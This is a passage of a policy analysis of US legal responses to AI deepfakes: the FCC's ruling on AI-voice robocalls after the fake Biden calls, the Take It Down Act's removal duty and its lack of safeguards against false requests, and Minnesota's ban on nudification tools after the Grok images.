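The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, nine weeks before the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. It wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the TCPA's prohibition and asked for comments. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, the attorneys general of 26 states replied that any AI technology that generates a human voice should count as artificial. In 2023 a federal appeals court had also described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence".

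The calls then sped up the process. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the ruling on 31 January, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA*. The commissioners adopted it on 2 February, and the FCC announced that the vote was unanimous. The ruling was released 18 days after the calls and 84 days after the inquiry began, the nearest equivalent to a bill's introduction. No commenter opposed the ruling's conclusions.

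Kramer later claimed credit, telling an interviewer that if he had not acted, "these regulations would have never changed". That is doubtful because the FCC had published its tentative answer in November and had the states' support in writing before he placed any calls. He probably changed the date of the ruling more than its content.

### Was a law missing?

The FCC hardly needed the ruling to cover the New Hampshire calls. Kramer's message was an audio file that a machine played to thousands of people, so it was a "prerecorded voice" under the TCPA whether or not a cloned voice was also "artificial". The FCC had already used the TCPA against voter suppression in 2023, when it fined John Burkman, Jacob Wohl and their firm $5,134,000 over a 2020 robocall scheme.

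The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits faking caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. The TRACED Act of 2019 gave the FCC stronger powers against robocalls and led to rules that make phone companies authenticate caller ID. It also required the FCC to designate an industry group to trace illegal calls back through the phone companies that carried them.

That group found that many of the Biden calls had entered the network through Lingo Telecom. On 6 February, two days before releasing its ruling, the FCC demanded that Lingo stop carrying illegal robocalls. It told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. New Hampshire's election lawyers sent an order under state election law to Life Corporation, whose equipment had placed the calls.

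An AI agent that composes its replies during a conversation plays no recording, so a company using one might have argued that the TCPA did not apply. The FCC's ruling usefully closed off that argument, but the New Hampshire case involved a different kind of call and did not depend on it.

### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling requires consent for AI-voice calls, whether or not they are truthful. A campaign can lawfully call people with a cloned voice if they agreed to such calls and the message identifies who is responsible. Kramer's calls would have needed consent even if every word had been true. The deception in them fell under the caller ID statute and New Hampshire's rules on political calls, and some states also have laws aimed at election deepfakes.

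According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the TCPA does not restrict recorded calls to landlines if they advertise nothing, so these calls need no consent. They seem to include many political messages.

The law is less clear on the scam that probably frightens people most, in which a parent hears a child's cloned voice begging for money. The Congressional Research Service thinks such a call is legally a robocall only if the scammer uses an autodialer, which stores or generates numbers and dials them. The FCC's ruling treats any call with an artificial voice as a robocall, however the caller dialled it. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a decision that points toward a narrower reading, in which the judge found no violation when a live operator placed a call and a recording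 played later. The scam is fraud either way, so the question matters more to businesses than to victims.

Text messages are a larger gap. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks said in 2024 that voice cloning in both calls and texts fell within the FCC's authority, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024), noted that the ruling required no consent for AI-written text. Courts have since read the voice provision narrowly:

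- In January 2026 a federal appeals court considered a Republican National Committee text that carried a video with a recorded voice. The court held that the provision did not apply because the recipient had to press play, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA* (2026).
- In June a Texas court dismissed a suit over "pre-recorded text messages" on the ground that the provision does not reach texts, as TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026) reported.

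A campaign could therefore text voters a cloned voice without breaking the artificial-voice rule, though other limits on automated texts might apply. Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, and the scammers most often made contact by text message.

### What happened to Kramer and Lingo

Four proceedings followed the calls, and none of them needed the February ruling.

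| Proceeding | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC case against Lingo | Caller ID authentication rules | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| FCC case against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine, September 2024, which he refuses to pay |
| New Hampshire criminal trial | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts, June 2025 |
| Civil suit by three voters and the League of Women Voters | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and two state laws on political calls | $22,500 and a nationwide injunction, November 2025; he refuses to pay |

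Lingo had given the calls the highest of three trust levels, which made other phone companies less likely to notice the spoofing (FCC, 2024). The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty. In the settlement, Lingo also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

The FCC reached Kramer's $6 million fine by verifying 3,000 of the calls, charging $1,000 for each and doubling the total because his conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. Its rules allowed up to $14,067 a call. The offence was using a false number, so Kramer would have broken the same law if a human impressionist had recorded the message, but the FCC treated the cloned voice as a reason for a higher penalty. All five commissioners had approved the proposed fine in May 2024, but Nathan Simington dissented from the final order, which gives no reasons for his vote.

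At his criminal trial, Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. He admitted arranging the calls and told jurors he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply, because the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its usual place in the calendar and the primary was only a straw poll.

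The civil suit required a lower standard of proof, and Kramer never answered it, so the court took the allegations as true. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc set out the damages in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), a report to the federal district court. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway. She found each entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state laws, and recommended tripling both amounts because Kramer had acted knowingly. The total was $7,500 each, a fifth of it from the TCPA. She found him liable under the TCPA without citing the FCC's ruling on AI voices.

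Kramer told reporters he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email that the Associated Press quoted in *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

Kramer can refuse to pay the FCC for now because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial over it. The government has five years from the FCC's order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in his case. Meanwhile, the fine accrues no interest and the FCC cannot use it against him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

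The Justice Department seldom sues over robocalls. It actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. During 2023, neither agency collected any of the robocall penalties imposed that year. In 2024 the department secured a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man, but it suspended a $10 million penalty against a company that could not pay.

Lingo had more to lose than Kramer because a phone company depends on other companies accepting its calls, and the FCC can cut off that access. A consultant like Kramer can place his next calls through another company. Better enforcement against people like him would require lawyers to collect the fines, and the ruling did not provide those lawyers.

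### Courts may disagree with the FCC

In 2024 most federal trial judges would have had to accept the FCC's reading of "artificial". The Hobbs Act sends challenges to FCC orders straight to the appeals courts, and seven of those courts had held that the Act bound trial courts to the agency's interpretations of the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025. Trial judges must now interpret statutes themselves while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

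A voter who sues over a cloned voice can therefore cite the ruling, but the judge may disagree with it. Its central point, that AI voices count as artificial, will probably survive, because that fits the ordinary meaning of the word and one appeals court has already described synthetic voices that way. The related rules look less secure. In March 2026 a Maryland judge called the FCC's demand for written consent to sales calls reasonable but declined to apply it, because Congress had asked only for express consent. The plaintiff had agreed to the calls over the phone, according to *TCPA Tracker March April 2026* (2026). On that reasoning, spoken consent would also be enough for a sales call in an AI voice.

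### Proposals and bills since the ruling

The FCC tried to go further while attention lasted. On 7 August 2024 it proposed rules on AI-generated calls (FCC, 2024), which Rosenworcel said would make callers disclose an AI voice at the start of the call. The agency was still working on AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency, and the Associated Press later saw signs of a shift towards looser regulation. The Congressional Research Service's survey of FCC activity up to May 2026 lists no final disclosure rule. It mentions an April 2026 proposal on what phone companies must find out about customers before letting them place calls, which is closer to what went wrong at Lingo.

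Congress has not legislated either. Within days of the New Hampshire calls, members announced a bill to double the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone on a call with intent to defraud. The QUIET Act, still pending in May 2026, would do the same and also require callers to disclose that they are using AI. Another pending bill would add identification standards for AI-generated messages to the statute. As of May 2026, neither chamber had held a hearing specifically on robocalls in the current Congress. Kramer has not paid his original penalty, so doubling it would have made no difference to him.

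The strongest pressure in 2026 has been to loosen the rules. In September the FCC asked for comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative group that wants political organisations to be able to call mobile phones with artificial or recorded voices without consent. The Club argued that the change would help campaigns reach more voters in more languages, and that the current rules restrict free speech (Swenson 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The National Consumer Law Center opposed the petition (Rouzer 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*), and one commissioner warned of a "tsunami of robocalls" (Schenck 2026, *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*).

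As of 7 October, the FCC was able to rule by the end of that month. A waiver would leave the 2024 interpretation intact, since an AI voice would still be "artificial", but it would remove the consent requirement from political calls to mobile phones, the type of call that prompted the 2024 ruling. The petition also complicates the opposition view. Nobody objected in 2024, but some organised callers clearly had an interest in the rule and pressed it once an election was near.

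Call counts can't show whether the ruling worked. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, but that total includes school closure notices and pharmacy reminders and doesn't count AI-voice calls separately. The largest recent enforcement effort relied on other rules. In August 2025 the FCC removed about 1,400 phone companies from the database of providers whose calls other companies may accept. That month 51 attorneys general also launched a campaign that sent warning letters to 37 providers.

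### The six design questions

| Question | Answer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Calls with an AI-generated voice, whatever the software | Good on technology, but misses texts and many landline calls |
| Trigger | Placing the call without prior express consent | Clear, and nobody has to complain first |
| Duty | Get consent, identify the caller, offer an opt-out on sales calls | Clear, but does not address deception |
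| Exceptions | Emergencies, and calls the FCC exempts | Sensible, though a waiver could be very wide |
| Enforcement | FCC fines, state lawsuits, and $500 or more per call for recipients | Many enforcers, but little success in collecting |
| Correction | The FCC can revise its reading and courts can reject it | Flexible, with no scheduled review |

Nearly every answer in the table comes from the 1991 Act or from rules the FCC had already made under it. In those 18 days, the agency decided only whether "artificial" included AI, and it had largely made up its mind in November. The ruling's clear trigger and its failure to address deception are therefore poor evidence about whether a government can design a law well in a hurry. The case does give some support to those who suspect that older law often already covers the conduct.

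The ruling also shows that an agency can act without waiting for a new statute. Starks presented it as an interim measure while Congress considered its own bills. Nobody had to draft definitions or find votes in two chambers, and companies knew the rule within weeks. But an agency can only interpret the wording of existing law. The FCC could not use a ruling on "artificial" voices to prohibit faking a candidate's voice in calls that people had agreed to receive, so states that wanted such a ban had to pass one themselves.

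## The Take It Down Act: a 48-hour removal duty and its gaps

The FCC could apply a 1991 statute to cloned voices, but no federal law fit fake nude images as neatly. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images, real or faked, shared without the consent of the person shown. The Act's notice-and-removal duty also requires platforms to take down such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

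Since 1998, American copyright law has had a removal system with safeguards against false complaints. Congress left those safeguards out of the Take It Down Act, although critics warned about false complaints before the final vote. The Act is therefore a good test of whether omitting such safeguards causes trouble in practice.

### From two schools to a federal law

In October 2023, students at high schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used "nudify" apps to turn classmates' social media photos into fake nudes. The law professor Jess Miers recounts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) that victims' families called for a federal law at a hearing in June 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained that Snapchat had left the Texas pictures up for about nine months, until his office contacted the company.

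Cruz introduced the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2024 with 13 cosponsors. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, held it up because he thought its language was vague and its criminal penalties were too broad. According to Miers, he negotiated a few modest changes after a backlash that included pressure from victims' families. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again, by unanimous consent, on 13 February 2025.

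On 28 April the House took up the bill under suspension of the rules, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, and passed it 409 to 2, according to LegisLetter's *S. 146*. One of the two opponents, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, warned that people would abuse it. A House committee had approved its own version, with a written report, but the House did not order that version printed until the day of the vote. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms got a year to prepare.

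The Take It Down Act was signed 19 months after the school cases, and victims could not use its removal duty until 31 months after them. The duty was still months from taking effect when the Grok images appeared in the winter of 2025–26. Counting from Cruz's bill, the law took 11 months to be signed. It took more than two years counting from Senator Mike Lee's *PROTECT Act* (2022), which already had sections on removing images shared without consent and on making it a crime to distribute them.

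The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of image abuse, had been at work even longer. It had promoted a model criminal law for about a decade, and most states had passed broadly similar laws. In 2022 Congress gave victims a federal right to sue whoever disclosed an intimate image of them, for money or a court order. That statute does not mention altered images, so it is unsettled whether victims of fakes can use it, according to *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) also ran a voluntary service for removing images of people under 18. That service is called Take It Down too, but NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* stresses that it is separate from the Act.

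### What eight months of redrafting changed

The Senate passed the final text of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) eight months after Cruz introduced his first version. Comparing the two versions shows what was fixed in that time.

| | Bill of June 2024 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes of adults | Same crime as real images, so prosecutors had to show a reasonable expectation of privacy | Separate crime, based on lack of consent |
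| Contents of a request | Signature, identification of the image, statement | The same, plus contact details and enough information to find the image |
| Copies | "Any identical copies" | "Known identical copies" |
| Breach by a platform | Any violation | Failure to "reasonably comply" |
| Penalty for a false request | None | None |
| Reply by the person who posted | None | None |

The change on fakes mattered because someone who made a fake nude from a public holiday photo could have argued that the 2024 wording did not cover him, since he had not intruded on a private moment. Other changes helped platforms, which no longer had to search for copies they did not know about.

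Redrafting may also have introduced a fault. The 2024 bill stated that a person "appears" in an intimate image if a realistic deepfake depicts them. The final Act instead created a separate crime for "digital forgeries", and its removal duty mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might conclude that the removal duty does not cover fakes, although the definitions give good reason to think it does, and the Act's full title includes "Technological Deepfakes".

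In those eight months nobody added protections for people whose posts are wrongly removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had published its objections by February 2025, so lack of time doesn't explain the omission well. It seems more likely that few members wanted to be seen slowing down the bill after what happened to Booker. Big technology companies did not press the point either, and Miers describes the industry's support for the Act as overwhelming.

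### Publishing as a crime

The Congressional Research Service counts seven separate offences, which cover real images and fakes, adults and minors, and threats as well as publication. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting;
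- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- publication caused harm or the defendant meant it to.

The fake must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, so the law does not cover an obvious cartoon. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor. When the image shows a minor, prosecutors need only show that the defendant knowingly published it and meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone.

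Two of the Act's terms could cause difficulty. Miers notes that "what is depicted" might mean the body, not the particular image. A court that read it that way could deny protection to anyone who has ever sold sexual pictures, including sex workers, whose material other people often republish. The Act also doesn't define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service, sending a picture to one person by direct message may not count. Courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

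The criminal part of the Act does not fit the school cases very well, because the people who made those pictures were mostly minors, and federal prosecutors rarely charge minors. For the girls pictured, the removal duty is the useful part.

### A genuine request and a false one

The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' posts, and to any service that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business. The law exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly publish their own material, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

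Suppose a faked nude of a 15-year-old appears on a photo-sharing app on a Friday night. At 10 a.m. on Saturday her father sends the app a request, which he may do as a person authorised to act for her. It has four parts:

1. A signature, which can be electronic.
2. Enough information to find the image, such as a link.
3. A short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details.
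4. Contact details.

Playboy asks for the same four things in the form on its *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page. The app must remove the picture as soon as possible, and by 10 a.m. on Monday. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies in that time. A cropped version is not identical, so her father may have to report it separately. If the picture has reached two other apps, he has to write to each of them.

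If the app ignores him, he can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. None of that money would go to the girl, and the Act does not let her sue the app.

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a topless protester at a demonstration, with her consent. A man who dislikes the protest sends the platform a removal request in her name, with a signature, a link, the required statement and a new email address. The platform has no legal duty to comply, because a valid request must come from the person shown or someone authorised to act for her. But the Act gives the platform no method for checking identity and only 48 hours to decide. The platform risks a penalty if it refuses a genuine request, whereas the Act protects it from liability for wrongly removing the picture as long as it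 acted in good faith on facts that made the publication look unlawful.

The Act does not require the platform to tell the photographer why it removed his picture, hear his side or restore the picture. He can use the platform's own appeals process, if it has one. The quickest remedy would probably be for the protester to write to the platform and say that she never complained, but someone would first have to tell her about the complaint made in her name. The Act does not punish the impostor, though the photographer might sue him under state law if he can identify him.

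Even a truthful removal request can suppress evidence. Suppose a politician sends a stranger an explicit photo of himself and later denies it, and she posts the photo as proof. She has probably not committed the crime, since the photo is arguably a matter of public concern. But the removal duty has no exception for public concern, and he did not consent to publication, so he can have the photo taken down. In a note to Miers's article, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this the "Anthony Weiner problem", after the New York congressman whose explicit messages ended his career.

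### What copyright law does differently

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets copyright owners ask platforms to remove infringing material. Congress could have copied its safeguards.

| | Copyright takedown | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Sworn statement | Sender confirms, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the copyright owner | None |
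| Telling the poster | Platform must do so promptly | No duty |
| Reply | Poster can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | None |
| Knowingly false claims | Sender can owe damages and legal costs | No penalty |
| Risk for a platform that does nothing | Loses its protection from copyright suits | Civil penalty for each violation |

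Miers adds that a vague description of the image might be enough under the Take It Down Act but would probably invalidate a copyright notice. The difference may be small, because both statutes require information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the material, and a court could easily read the two phrases the same way.

Copyright law's safeguards against false takedown notices are also weaker than they look. The perjury clause covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner, not whether the material infringes. Courts have held that a sender who honestly but wrongly believes it infringes is not liable, so few posters win damages.

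Copying the counter-notice from copyright law would have been a mistake, because the person who posts a nude picture out of revenge is often the one most likely to insist that it was consensual. Under the copyright procedure, he could get it restored within three weeks unless the victim went to court. A better version would keep the picture down while the platform considered his reply. Congress could also have required platforms to tell posters about a removal and made it an offence to impersonate a victim, neither of which would have slowed genuine requests.

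### Four objections and the replies to them

Critics worry most about abuse. All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 20 other groups think the wording creates serious problems for everyone, not just the people it targets. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that platforms have a reason to remove too much, because they face penalties for leaving material up and have immunity for removing it, and that critics fear for satire, art and journalism. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the new crime but warned that the removal duty was open to misuse and could end up hurting victims. The group had campaigned for years to make this conduct a crime, so its warning is hard to dismiss as indifference to victims.

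Supporters reply that delay harms a victim far more than a wrongful removal harms most posters. Cruz argued that quick removal spares victims repeated trauma. Platforms also don't have to grant every request, since the duty covers only valid ones and the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply". The FTC itself assumes that platforms will refuse some requests, since it advises them to explain why when they do.

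A second worry is that the Act exempts email but not end-to-end encrypted services, on which only the sender and recipient can read a message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has argued that such services could not comply without weakening their encryption. The statute's wording eases this worry somewhat, because it refers to images "published" on a platform and to "known" copies, and a company doesn't know about a copy it cannot see. But the FTC lists messaging among the services covered and tells businesses that intimate content might appear in messages. A company could meet the duty by acting only on what a recipient reports, though it is unclear whether the FTC would accept that.

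Critics also fear that the government will enforce the law selectively. Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", adding that nobody gets treated worse online than he does. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative suggested that platforms close to the administration might feel safe ignoring complaints. *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (Feiner, 2026), a report for The Verge, warns in its subheading of "a gift to government censors".

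The Act does limit what a hostile official can do. It covers only nude or sexual images, and only the person shown or a representative can make a request. It is therefore hard to see how it could be used against ordinary political criticism, such as a written post or a picture of a clothed person, unless a platform removes content before checking it. The FTC sent reminder letters to Meta and TikTok, but also to X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had been a close ally of the president. Letters take little effort, though, and a fairer test of whether the agency enforces the Act evenly would be which companies it sues.

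The remaining objection is constitutional. The Act restricts speech because of its content, so courts may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. The Congressional Research Service reports that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images, most of them under that test. The federal crime resembles those laws, so it seems fairly likely to survive a challenge, but they have no equivalent of the removal duty. Lawsuits over similar rules for social media will probably influence whether the duty survives before anyone challenges it directly, because the companies with the money to sue supported the Act and benefit from its immunity.

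A platform sued by the FTC over the removal duty could also argue that section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from some liability, protects it. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, but it can sometimes block other government claims, and Congress did not say how it applies to the duty. The FTC would have to persuade a judge that the newer law prevails.

### Seven months of enforcement

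In May 2026, about a week before the deadline, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026). The next day it sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal (FTC, 2026).

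The FTC's (2026) template for those letters shows that they were not formal findings. In it, the FTC asked recipients to get in touch within 48 hours to discuss how they would comply. A complaint form is a rather weak remedy for a tool built solely to make the fakes, and bans on such tools are a separate matter. A service that shows its output only to the user who requested it may also argue that it has published nothing.

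In late September, the FTC was still asking the public for reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December. Seven months is short for a federal investigation, so this doesn't prove neglect. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CyberScoop that parts of the FTC's approach, such as simple reporting options, match best practice. But she warned that the work would need staff and technology on the scale of a major social media company.

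Prosecutors have moved faster. On 8 September 2026 a court in Ohio sentenced James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. He had harassed women he knew with threats and with real and AI-generated sexual images, and had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum is two or three years for each offence, so most of his sentence probably comes from the other charges, which fall under older laws.

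His case is still some evidence that a law was missing. Ohio has no statute specifically on deepfakes, so without the Act prosecutors might have had no charge that fitted the fakes of adult women. But Strahler pleaded guilty, so his case did not test the Act in court. Federal prosecutors in New York have announced two more arrests, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

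The government has also used the Act to take websites offline. In June 2026 it seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which hosted sexual fakes of politicians, journalists, actors and other well-known women. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) called this the first domain seizure under the Act. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos showing 14,000 people, and police in Nice arrested a man they accused of helping to run CFake. The seizure relied on a clause that lets the government confiscate property used to commit the crime. It probably helped the victims more than sending separate removal requests to a site whose terms asked celebrities who complained why they felt disadvantaged.

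Edelman's work on symbolic laws encourages the suspicion that Congress passed the Act only to reassure people, but these cases are evidence against it, because prosecutors are using the Act. The suspicion fits the removal duty better, but only if the FTC keeps sending letters without bringing cases. The FTC already had some power in this area. In 2018 it sued the operators of a "revenge porn" site under its general authority over unfair business practices, a case its warning letters mention. But it had no rule that set a deadline for every platform.

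Wrongful removals are much harder to trace. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse or how many turn out to be false, and a poster may never learn that a picture was removed because of a request. A lack of well-known cases would therefore be weak evidence that abuse is rare. Miers wrote a year before the duty began and was predicting from the text of the Act. The prediction is reasonable, since people have long used false copyright notices to get criticism removed, but those notices do not show how often people will falsely claim to be in a nude picture.

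### The gaps that FTC guidance filled

The FTC has published advice to businesses on several points that the statute leaves open.

| Gap or doubt in the statute | What the FTC advises |
|---|---|
| Does the removal duty cover fakes? | Yes, including images made with AI |
| Can someone without an account make a request? | Yes, and platforms should make it easy |
| Will the person who complained hear back? | Platforms should give each request a number and report the result, with reasons for a refusal |
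| What about new uploads of an image already removed? | Consider hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it, and share the fingerprints with other platforms |
| What efforts to find copies are "reasonable"? | Victims need not report duplicates, but no clear standard |
| Will the person who posted the image hear about its removal? | Nothing |
| What happens to someone who files a false request? | Nothing |

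The FTC's guidance quickly fixed problems that victims would face but not those that posters would face, which is roughly what we'd expect if the agency listens to the people Congress passed the law to help. These fixes are fragile because a court need not accept the FTC's view that the removal duty covers fakes, and a later commission could change its advice.

Private firms have filled part of the remaining gap. Orrick, a law firm that advises technology companies, recommends telling both the complainant and the poster about the final decision and keeping records of every request. A large platform can do this easily, but a volunteer who runs a small forum has the same 48 hours and no legal department, since the Act has no exemption for size. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the word "primarily", which determines whether a site counts as a forum, is open to argument. The National Law Review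 gives the example of a fitness app where members share workout photos. Its operators can't be sure whether they need a removal process, and the cautious choice is to build one.

This distribution of burdens fits the opposition view better than the haste view. Large platforms already had reporting tools and staff to run them. The remaining burdens fall mostly on small sites and wrongly accused posters, who had few lobbyists in 2025.

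### How the Act scores on design

| Question | Answer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Real images and realistic fakes, on services that mainly host users' posts | Good on technology, but doubtful on private messages and on fakes in the removal duty |
| Trigger | A written request with four parts | Clear, but with no means of checking who sent it |
| Duty | Remove the image and known identical copies within 48 hours | Precise, though too slow for a picture that is going round a school |
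| Exceptions | The crime excuses police work, medical uses, reports of abuse and matters of public concern, but most of these are missing from the removal duty | Good for the crime, poor for removal |
| Enforcement | Prison terms, confiscation, and FTC penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | Prosecutors are active, but the removal duty is almost untested |
| Correction | No scheduled review, sunset clause, published figures or reply for posters | Poor |

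The Act's criminal provision is better designed than its removal duty, although Congress passed both in the same votes. Campaigners had worked on the criminal provision for about a decade, and state courts had examined laws much like it. A federal removal duty for intimate images had no such history, and Congress did not adapt the safeguards in the nearest model, copyright takedown. The difference seems to come more from preparation than from the speed of the final vote.

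The Act is weakest at correcting mistakes, but this is probably the easiest part to improve. Congress could require large platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they refuse and how many removals they later reverse. The FTC could ask for the same figures when it investigates a complaint. Until someone collects them, only posters who have worked out what happened can report a wrongful removal.

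## Deepfake bans passed almost unanimously and tested in court

No court has yet ruled on the Take It Down Act's removal duty, but judges have considered several state deepfake laws. Those cases help test whether laws passed almost unanimously survive in court. The haste view predicts that many will be struck down, while the opposition view predicts that laws on sexual images will outlast laws on political speech.

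Minnesota has banned both election deepfakes and tools that make fake nudes. Only one legislator voted against the 2026 ban on fake-nude tools, and within five months a federal appeals court had put it on hold. The same court had earlier left the state's 2023 ban on election deepfakes in force.

### The Grok images

The Grok images that prompted the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act spread on X around New Year 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok a feature that let users edit a picture and post the result with one click. A study of the feature's first 11 days estimated that about 65% of the images, or about 3 million, were realistic and sexualised. That was 190 a minute, and some 23,000 of them were of children. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, gave these figures to Minnesota legislators, and the state Attorney General's Office repeated them in court in its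 *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

"Sexualised" is broader than "nude". Much of the outcry was about pictures of people in bikinis and underwear, which a law limited to complete nudity would have missed.

Grok's operators added guardrails two weeks after the controversy began, but some users reported that they could still make such images, according to Lawfare. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would also have cut off many uses unrelated to nudity, a problem for any rule aimed at a general-purpose tool.

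xAI also promised in January to block edits of real people into revealing clothing wherever local law forbids them. Few laws did so then. Most American deepfake laws punish the people who make or share the images, not the makers of the tools, as Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, explained.

### How the Minnesota bill passed

The Minnesota bill, HF 1606, predates the Grok scandal. A House member introduced it on 26 February 2025, and the House did almost nothing with it for a year, according to the Minnesota Legislature's official bill history, *HF 1606*.

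The bill also had a local cause. In June 2024 a Minnesota woman learned that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had used a family photo from her private Facebook page to make pornographic images and videos. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. She and two other victims testified to a House committee on 19 February 2026. One of the three had missed two months of work and gone into debt while helping to find and warn the others. Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, told the committee that "we can't really afford to wait any longer".

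The House passed the bill on 23 April and the Senate on 29 April, with a combined vote of 197 to 1. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. The law took about four months counting from the event at New Year, and 14 months counting from the bill's introduction, but the House did nearly all its work in the last ten weeks.

Legislators used some of that time to redraft. The original bill, as described in Pampuch's *Bill Summary H.F. 1606* (2026), barred the owner of a website or app from letting people use it to nudify an image. By March, Pampuch's next summary listed a ban on advertising such tools, a ban on nudifying an image on a user's behalf, and a definition of "technical skill". The ban on nudifying for a user suits chatbots, which make the picture themselves. None of the changes limited the bill to cases where the person shown had not consented.

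### What the ban covers

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, as enacted, defines nudifying as altering or generating an image "to depict an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The law prohibits a tool's owner from allowing this, even unknowingly. It exempts only tools that require the user's own technical or artistic skill.

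The table shows how this would apply when someone gives a one-click AI tool a photo of a clothed person and gets a realistic result.

| Use | Has the tool's owner broken the law? |
|---|---|
| A student makes a nude picture of a classmate | Yes |
| A woman makes a nude picture of herself | Yes, because consent makes no difference |
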